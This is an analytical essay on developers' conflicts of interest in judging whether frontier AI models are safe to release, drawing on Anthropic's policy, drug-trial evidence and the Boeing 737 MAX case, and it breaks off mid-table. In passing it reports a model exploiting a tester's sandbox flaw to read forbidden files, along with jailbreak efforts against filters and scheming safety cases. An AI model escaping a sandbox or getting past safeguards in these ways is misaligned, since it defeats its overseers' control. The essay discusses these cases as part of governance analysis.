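# Can AI developers be trusted to judge whether their own models are safe to release?

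## How a developer decides that a model is safe to release

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The knowledge that makes a model useful to a microbiologist or a network engineer can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Before a developer releases a model, it therefore has to conclude that the model is safe enough with the measures meant to limit harm from it. This conclusion is called the release-safety judgement, and the company that makes it also earns money from the release.

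Developers usually set out their release process in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A framework sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards or some other action. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, checking users' identities, and securing the model's weights, the trained parameters that in effect are the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent.

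Anthropic has since rewritten that framework in full. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. One example of the policy in practice is a model that Anthropic released under it on 1 September, in two configurations with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release.

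### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Testing starts before training ends. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model, saved at different points in training, and bases its decision on the release candidate's results and the trend across earlier snapshots. Some of the evidence comes from automated tests, in which the model does tasks that software can grade. Other evidence comes from red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and from uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

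The developer chooses which tests to run and can drop them later. Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list in October 2024, saying that predefined tests may miss new risks or indicate danger too early. In its current policy, it writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It plans to drop a test in which a model designs DNA fragments that could get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the fragments would work in a laboratory. It may also skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and would probably not change the conclusion. These reasons are sensible, but Anthropic assesses them itself.

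It is harder to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's capabilities. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because the prompt was poor, it had no tools, or its safety training made it refuse. For this reason, Anthropic ran its red teaming, its uplift trials and some automated biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks, but Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, or prompting it to reason step by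 step. The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Still, weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

### Comparing the results with thresholds

Two of the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use an existing type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without the help they would otherwise need from one of the world's few hundred or so leading specialists.

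In tests on known weapons, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA-screening test, it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, well below the level that would indicate even low concern. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may cross" the threshold. It did not need a firmer conclusion because it had already decided to treat the model as though it had crossed and to apply the matching safeguards.

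The finding on novel weapons was an unqualified no, although the evidence was mixed. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the insight of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists' plans, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely closed the gap with specialists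 in this scenario.

That is uncomfortably close to what the threshold describes, but the exercise was defensive and concerned a plant disease, and the specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical problems. Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration, and on mistakes that only an expert would catch. It acknowledged some uncertainty and put expanded biology safeguards in place anyway. A different panel could reasonably have concluded from the same results that the model had crossed the threshold.

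A developer may also draw no conclusion from an ambiguous result. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed so easy that it would not separate strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the use of simulated people would be just as much a reason to doubt a reassuring score.

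Some thresholds are hard to test. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects two years' worth of AI progress in one year, double the earlier pace, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. No test gives that rate of progress, so staff have to estimate it from internal measures and their own experience of working with the model. In February 2026, writing about an earlier form of this threshold, Anthropic conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

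By November this difficulty was visible in two public Anthropic documents, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In the system card for its next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading. The outside evaluator METR had already assessed the mid-July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

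### Safeguards and the risk that remains

Once a developer decides, or chooses to assume, that a model has reached a threshold, it has to give the model suitable safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the safeguards), intelligence on likely attackers, and controls against theft of the weights.

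The strictness of the filters is partly a commercial choice, since every false alarm inconveniences a customer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Caution and the wish to launch early both favoured a blunt filter. For Fable 5.1, the company kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity but reduced false alarms and let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

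Some risk always remains, and the developer must decide whether it is acceptable. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the remaining chemical and biological risk "low, but still not negligible". Its estimate of the risk that the model's own misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe rose from very low to low after incidents in cybersecurity testing made the company less certain. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit on risk. Its recommendations for the whole industry ask for a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. For its own models, Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. Other companies are no more exact. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

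An unfavourable safety assessment does not automatically halt a release either. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version is weaker on this point and commits the company to delay only in specified situations. One is a clear lead over every competitor with a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Another is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, in which case Anthropic must match them before going ahead. In other situations, it "would strongly consider" pausing.

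### The written case and the sign-off

Anthropic explains its reasoning in a system card released with each model and in a risk report published every three to six months. The risk report covers all the company's public models, along with unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, reaches an overall assessment through a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each step, a safety case. The system card for a new model then only has to show whether the model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report.

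The company's own specialists draft the risk report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who is responsible for carrying out the policy and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

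The policy ordinarily gives a veto only to the chief executive and the officer, and it has no rule for what happens if they disagree. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The trust can also demand an outside review at any time, and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously.

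Even this much clarity is unusual. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often left it unclear who had the final say, and that companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. They scored documents, and a company may be stricter or laxer in practice.

Anthropic publishes a card of test results alongside the model, so the public sees them only after the company has decided to release it. The card for the September release runs to more than 200 pages and includes unflattering results, among them a case in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have reached. Outside evaluators contributed, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

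### Forms of release

How widely a developer releases a model determines how much harm a mistake can do. The narrowest release is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model and the company can switch it off at any time. Internal use can still be dangerous, because a model working inside an AI company could in principle tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally.

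Access for selected partners comes next. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, the policy did not require this restriction; the company made a separate judgement about cyber risk. The policy's current version still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

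Most people use frontier models over the internet, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore tighten a filter overnight, close an account or withdraw the model. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, following a US government export-control directive. Withdrawal prevents further use but cannot undo what users have already learned or done.

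A developer cannot undo an open-weight release. Anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and retrain them, including to remove the refusals. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to these copies, and the developer cannot recall them if a dangerous use comes to light a year later. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to be right about what people will be able to do with the model in the future, with tools that may not exist yet. Anyone who obtained a hosted model's stolen weights could do much the same things with them, which is why security counts as a safeguard.

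### Why the developer is the judge

Developers judge their own models partly for practical reasons. The evidence for Mythos 5.1 came from snapshots taken during training, a version that did not refuse requests, logs of how the model behaved inside the company, and estimates of how fast the company's own research was moving. The developer holds all of this evidence and employs many of the people who know best how to get the most out of the model. An outsider repeating the judgement would need the company's cooperation at almost every step.

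The rest of the reason is legal, since most laws so far require frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk but leave the release decision to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These laws grew out of the companies' own policies, as GovAI observes, so a developer still writes much of the standard it has to meet. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for such laws, and Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The June export-control directive shows that a government can interrupt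 a release by other means, but it did not create a procedure for approving one.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

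## What a conflict of interest is and how it weakens a finding that a model is safe

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as profit, could unduly influence a judgement that should serve a primary interest, such as public safety. The concept comes from the law on trustees and others who have a duty to act for someone else. Medicine's best-known definition comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), which describes a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary interest, such as financial gain (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

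In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine reworded the definition of a conflict of interest. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it defined a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. A conflict therefore exists even if the secondary interest sways no one. The committee stressed that most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one. Rules usually focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts people more.

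A developer's judgement about whether its model is safe to release fits the definition because the primary interest depends on what the judgement is for. A developer that publishes a safety framework tells the public that it assesses severe risks, and people rely on the assessment for that purpose. One could say that the company's primary interest is profit, since its directors ordinarily answer to shareholders, whereas a doctor's profession puts the patient first. But that doesn't change the purpose of the safety judgement.

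*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defends a stricter view, that developers owe their users a duty of loyalty and a conflict of interest breaches that duty even if it harms nobody. The paper is about assistants that might serve the developer's wish to keep users engaged. Its view is hard to apply to release decisions, because most of the people an engineered pathogen would harm are not the developer's customers. The 2009 definition is enough for deciding how far to believe a safety finding.

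The committee also distinguished conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two primary interests compete. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a developer deciding whether to release it faces a real dilemma about the public good. But the developer also has a financial interest, which always favors release. "The benefits outweigh the risks" can be a sound reason to release a model, but it is also the reason that an assessor swayed by money would find most persuasive.

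### Bad faith, incompetence and overconfidence

Saying that a developer has a conflict of interest does not accuse it of anything, because "the conflict lies in the situation," as the US Office of Research Integrity's *Conflicts of Interest (COI)* puts it. People still take offence. A correspondent of the *New England Journal of Medicine* called critics of medical researchers' financial ties with drug companies "pharmascolds". The journal's former editor Marcia Angell replied in *We don’t know whether conflicts of interest influence researchers* (2016), where she acknowledged the uncertainty but said that conflicts certainly might influence them.

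A developer could wrongly conclude that its model cannot help anyone make a weapon through bad faith, incompetence or honest overconfidence. Its staff might know that the evidence points the other way, not know how to get the best performance out of the model, or do careful work but trust it too much. All three could happen at an organisation with nothing to gain, but a conflict of interest can make each more likely, for instance because people check a welcome result less than an unwelcome one. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that unintentional bias can be a worse threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people affected do not know that their behaviour has changed.

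These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found important gaps but attributed them to the current state of the field rather than to anything specific to the company. A weak safety case is therefore poor evidence that the developer's judgement was swayed.

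We should learn more from the direction of a developer's errors, since an interest in release would produce mistakes that favour release. This test is imperfect, though, because immature methods can produce the same mistakes without a financial motive. Weak elicitation, for example, underestimates what a model can do, which also favours release.

Distinguishing a conflict of interest from bad faith, incompetence and overconfidence matters mainly because they need different remedies. Penalties deter bad faith, training reduces incompetence, and better methods or a second opinion can correct overconfidence, but none of these removes a conflict of interest. A developer that corrects one mistaken finding makes its next finding under the same pressures, so *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* recommends structures that insulate decisions from commercial pressure.

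### The interests on each side

Revenue is the most obvious reason to release a model. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it disclosed revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year, or about $90 million a day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs*, 2026). Delaying one model would cost much less than $90 million a day because customers would keep paying for the older models, but some customers might leave for a competitor.

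The company also has to satisfy investors and suppliers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can meet those commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors put in more money, and both are easier with a leading model on sale. It also has a reason to want to be first. By Mowshowitz's account, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to speed up the development of better ones.

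Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, their price will respond to every launch and delay, and staff who hold shares will have a personal stake in that price. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval the company needs for some of its riskier decisions. But Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it could afford to hold a model back for some time.

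Other interests favour caution. A developer can lose its reputation, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's filing lists even damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business. Companies and government agencies hesitate to buy AI systems they do not trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that one accident can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Developers also face lawsuits, such as those against Character.ai over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Some staff fear catastrophic misuse and may object or resign if they think a release is reckless.

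Several of these interests can work both for and against safety. A company needs to look safe to keep a good reputation, and it can sometimes do so by keeping quiet about risks. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that the companies best placed to understand the risks have both reputational and economic reasons to underplay them. Convictions can also favour release, because an employee who believes that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead has a moral reason to keep it there.

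Revenue from a launch arrives within weeks, while a catastrophe might take years or never happen, and most of its victims would be outside the company. The developer's interests therefore probably favor release even when the evidence about safety is evenly balanced.

### The argument against relying on developers

The case against taking a developer's word can be set out in four premises:

1. Developers gain from releasing their models.
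2. The evidence about a model's safety leaves room for discretion.
3. Interests sway discretionary judgements, often without the judge noticing.
4. Outsiders cannot see or correct the sway.

If all four premises are true, a developer's finding that its model is safe deserves less confidence than the same finding, on the same evidence, from someone with nothing to gain. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go much further and call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". The premises do not support that claim, because an assessor swayed by a conflict of interest can still be right most of the time, and an outsider with poor access to the model could easily do worse.

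Defenders of the developers can answer the first premise by saying that unsafe products are bad for business. Aviation gives this reply some support. Brundage and colleagues recall that leaders of the American aircraft industry backed compulsory federal certification in 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without it. But those leaders wanted a rule that bound every manufacturer, and did not ask the public to trust each company's word. The industry as a whole may gain from restraint even when each developer gains from going ahead, because a developer that is cautious on its own bears expenses that a less careful competitor can avoid while making the same safety claims.

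One could object to the second premise because many tests produce numbers and developers set thresholds in advance. If a model fails at every dangerous task despite a serious effort to elicit its abilities, there is little to interpret. Discretion matters when a model is close to a threshold, as some frontier models now are. Anthropic's finding on novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.1 was one such close call. A developer can make such a finding matter less by applying strong safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did.

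The third premise draws the most personal objection, which is that the people who run these evaluations often chose the work because they worry about the risks, and would not let money change their findings. Doctors had made the same argument to the National Academies committee, which answered that outsiders usually cannot establish anyone's motives, least of all an institution's, and that trying to do so would be slow and intrusive. That is a good reason not to rely on assurances of integrity, but it does not show that interests sway judgements. Showing that requires evidence from a field in which people with and without a financial stake have judged the same kind of thing.

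### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence, because most trials declare who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

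Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would do so at that ratio. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low in quality.

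Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard signs of bias, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. However, conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). This finding is the closest to a release-safety judgement, in which a company must decide what a set of mixed results means.

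A simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials can mislead, because companies may pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by its manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three funded by others. Across the sample, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

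Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently in ways she could observe. Most of the gap arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them. This kind of bias can arise without anyone falsifying a result. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes another way it can happen, in which companies support honest scientists whose topics and methods tend to produce findings the companies welcome.

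One exception to this pattern is in animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that the drugs appeared more effective in studies without industry sponsorship. A possible explanation is that a company preparing an expensive human trial loses money if it misjudges the animal results. AI developers have a similar reason to measure their models' abilities accurately, because they need to know what they are selling. Their conflict of interest is more likely to affect what they conclude from the measurements. Even among the statin studies, 18 of the 19 sponsored by industry reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

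The comparison with AI holds best for how influence enters a study. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, and her colleagues say in a Medical Xpress report (2017) that it can enter through how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, select what to report and word the conclusion. An AI developer makes all of these choices when it tests a model, and it has more freedom to change its tests along the way. Anthropic had good reasons to give up its fixed list of evaluations, but the change moved it away from the practice that seems to have reduced bias in medicine.

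The comparison with drug research fails in an important respect, because the strongest drug figures concern whether a product works, while a release-safety judgement concerns whether it does harm. On harms, Lundh and colleagues had only four papers and a risk ratio of 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large bias, no bias or a bias in the other direction. Oostrom's main mechanism, in which drug companies leave disappointing trials unpublished, also applies only in part. A developer that publishes a system card with every major model cannot quietly omit the whole assessment, though it can still omit individual tests.

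There is less direct evidence about AI research. Strauss and colleagues sorted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by topic and found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as persuasion and medical errors. They blame commercial incentives, but these can explain only a small part of the neglect because the university figure was almost as low.

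### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a closer parallel to judging whether an AI model is safe to release. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers such as Boeing appoint their own employees to check designs on its behalf, so those employees help decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly. Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it was acting on false readings from a single faulty sensor.

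The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, which had some 45 people to oversee them. Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

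In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the responding representatives said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee documented several cases in which representatives knew something important that the FAA did not. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Several representatives knew about the test but did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. Another representative asked in 2016 what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues reviewed the question, found no real breach of requirements and made minor adjustments, and the concern never reached the FAA.

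People answered the question the rules required them to answer and left out what the regulator would have wanted to know. None of this required anyone to lie about a test. Unions representing FAA engineers had warned in February 2017 that it "contradicts human nature" to expect a company under financial pressure to always make the right findings about its own products.

The FAA had serious grounds for defending its record. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The agency told reporters that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* records. The House committee answered that past success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. But the Democratic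 majority's staff wrote the committee's report, and it examines a single failure that everyone already knew about, so it can show how a conflict of interest does damage but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Aviation relied heavily on manufacturer self-attestation, which is hard to reconcile with Williams and Scurrell's claim that the industry "rejects manufacturer self-attestation". Aviation was still very safe for years, probably because it had so many other safeguards. Brundage and colleagues mention advance approval of designs, compulsory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability. Boeing's representatives also checked against detailed written standards, and a regulator could refuse to certify the aircraft.

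AI developers resemble Boeing in that their own staff judge the product while the company races competitors, and a worrying result can stay inside the company. AI developers have far fewer safeguards around that judgment than Boeing had. Their one advantage is that they can change or withdraw a hosted model within hours, whereas the 737 MAX was grounded for at least 18 months. The comparison is also imperfect because the conflict of interest was not the only cause of the crashes. Boeing's engineers made mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react, and engineers with no stake in the outcome could have made them too.

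### What outsiders can see

The objection to the fourth premise is that somebody would notice if a developer's judgement were badly skewed, because frontier developers already reveal a great deal in their system cards, including embarrassing results, and anyone with an account can look for further faults.

Outsiders might notice that a company has misjudged a model's safety, but often too late. The National Academies committee observed that people who are competent to judge a decision may be unable to do so until the damage has occurred. This is a particular problem with open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Published documents also cover only the tests that the company ran and chose to report. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. Several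 of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. They therefore have a secondary interest too, although readers can check their claim about testing by reading a system card.

Declaring a conflict does not solve the problem either. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published an article which concluded that diet pills were less dangerous than obesity, and it later emerged that one author was a consultant to a company that made such pills. Jerome Kassirer, another former editor of the journal, told The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, that even a reader who knows about a conflict does not "know how to interpret" what the author says. The conclusion may be correct, slightly biased or badly wrong.

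Still, the fourth premise is the easiest to make false. Registration let outsiders see which drug trials had gone unreported. A third-party assessor with enough access could do something similar for AI, if its income does not depend on pleasing the developer.

### What a pass and a warning are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much bias could matter. Suppose 1,000 models come up for release and one in ten is unsafe. An assessor with no stake in the release passes 20 per cent of the unsafe models and 90 per cent of the safe ones. An assessor under pressure to release passes 60 per cent of the unsafe models and 98 per cent of the safe ones.

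| | Disinterested assessor | Pressured assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models passed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Safe models passed, out of 900 | 810 | 882 |
| Chance that a passed model is unsafe | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% | 60 ÷ 942 = 6.4% |
| Unsafe models flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Safe models flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Chance that a flagged model is unsafe | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 40 ÷ 58 = 69% |

Before any assessment, each model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. A pass from the disinterested assessor cuts this to 2.4 per cent, but a pass from the pressured one cuts it only to 6.4 per cent. The pressured assessor's pass is still evidence of safety, but it is much weaker, and this assessor lets through three times as many unsafe models. The benefit is that the pressured assessor holds back only 18 safe models instead of 90. Someone who thinks that delays do great harm and that most unsafe models do little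 might even prefer the pressured assessor.

Kassirer's difficulty applies to this calculation too. If the public cannot tell which kind of assessor passed a model, and thinks the two equally likely, it should put the chance that the model is dangerous at 4.5 per cent. The public therefore trusts an honest and careful developer less than it deserves, which gives the developer a reason to want outside checks.

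Pressure makes a warning stronger evidence, however. When the pressured assessor flags a model, the chance that the model is unsafe is 69 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the disinterested assessor. Pressure halves the number of correct warnings but cuts false alarms by four fifths, on the assumption that the pressured assessor gives a warning only when the evidence is hard to explain away. If pressure instead suppressed half of all warnings at random, the remaining ones would be no more reliable than before.

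Courts use similar reasoning when they give weight to statements that people make against their own interests. Anthropic could lose customers over its admissions about Mythos 5.1, such as the sandbox incident and the higher estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour, so these admissions deserve more weight than a reassuring finding backed by equally good evidence.

Some warnings help the company that issues them, though. A company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also telling customers how capable it is. Warnings can also offer legal protection. Anthropic's stock-market filing spends 90 pages on risk and mentions an "existential risk to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports, but companies list risks in such documents partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s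 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. We learn less from a broad warning like this than from a specific admission about a particular model.

Some statements are hard to classify. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. As a safety finding, this is an admission that could oblige the company to take further precautions. But Anthropic had also told investors that its success depends on using AI to build better AI, so it may have been good news to them.

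## Whether developers keep the rules they set for themselves

A developer writes its safety framework before it knows what it will have to give up to follow each rule. By the time a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, the company may have customers waiting and a competitor close behind. How it acts then is some of the best evidence we have about whether commercial interests sway its judgement.

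People who accuse developers of breaking their promises often conflate different kinds of conduct. A developer breaks a commitment if it does something its rules forbid at the time. If it changes a rule before the rule applies, it does nothing forbidden. It can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, for instance by running a required test too hastily to find much. A breach is the worst sign for a company's honesty, but a change can be just as bad for the public, because they lose the protection the rule gave them.

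Outright breaches are hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Insiders can also disagree about what a commitment requires, and therefore about whether the company kept it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's current policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3, which included a security standard for model weights. People disagreed about whether the standard required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. Karnofsky considers that stricter goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic probably met the looser one even without the limits on outgoing data that it had worked hard to build.

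### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic defined the first sets in detail and left the later ones largely blank, expecting to fill them in as it learned more.

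The rule made a difference at least once. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, before it had established that the model needed them. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments that had other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. A critic commenting on his post guessed anyone determined could still get past the filters in about ten hours. Another commenter, who had helped break the biology filters, put the work at about 40 person-hours and said Anthropic had since fixed the flaw.

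Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, changed what would happen at higher levels of capability. The main differences, drawn from GovAI's analysis, are these:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
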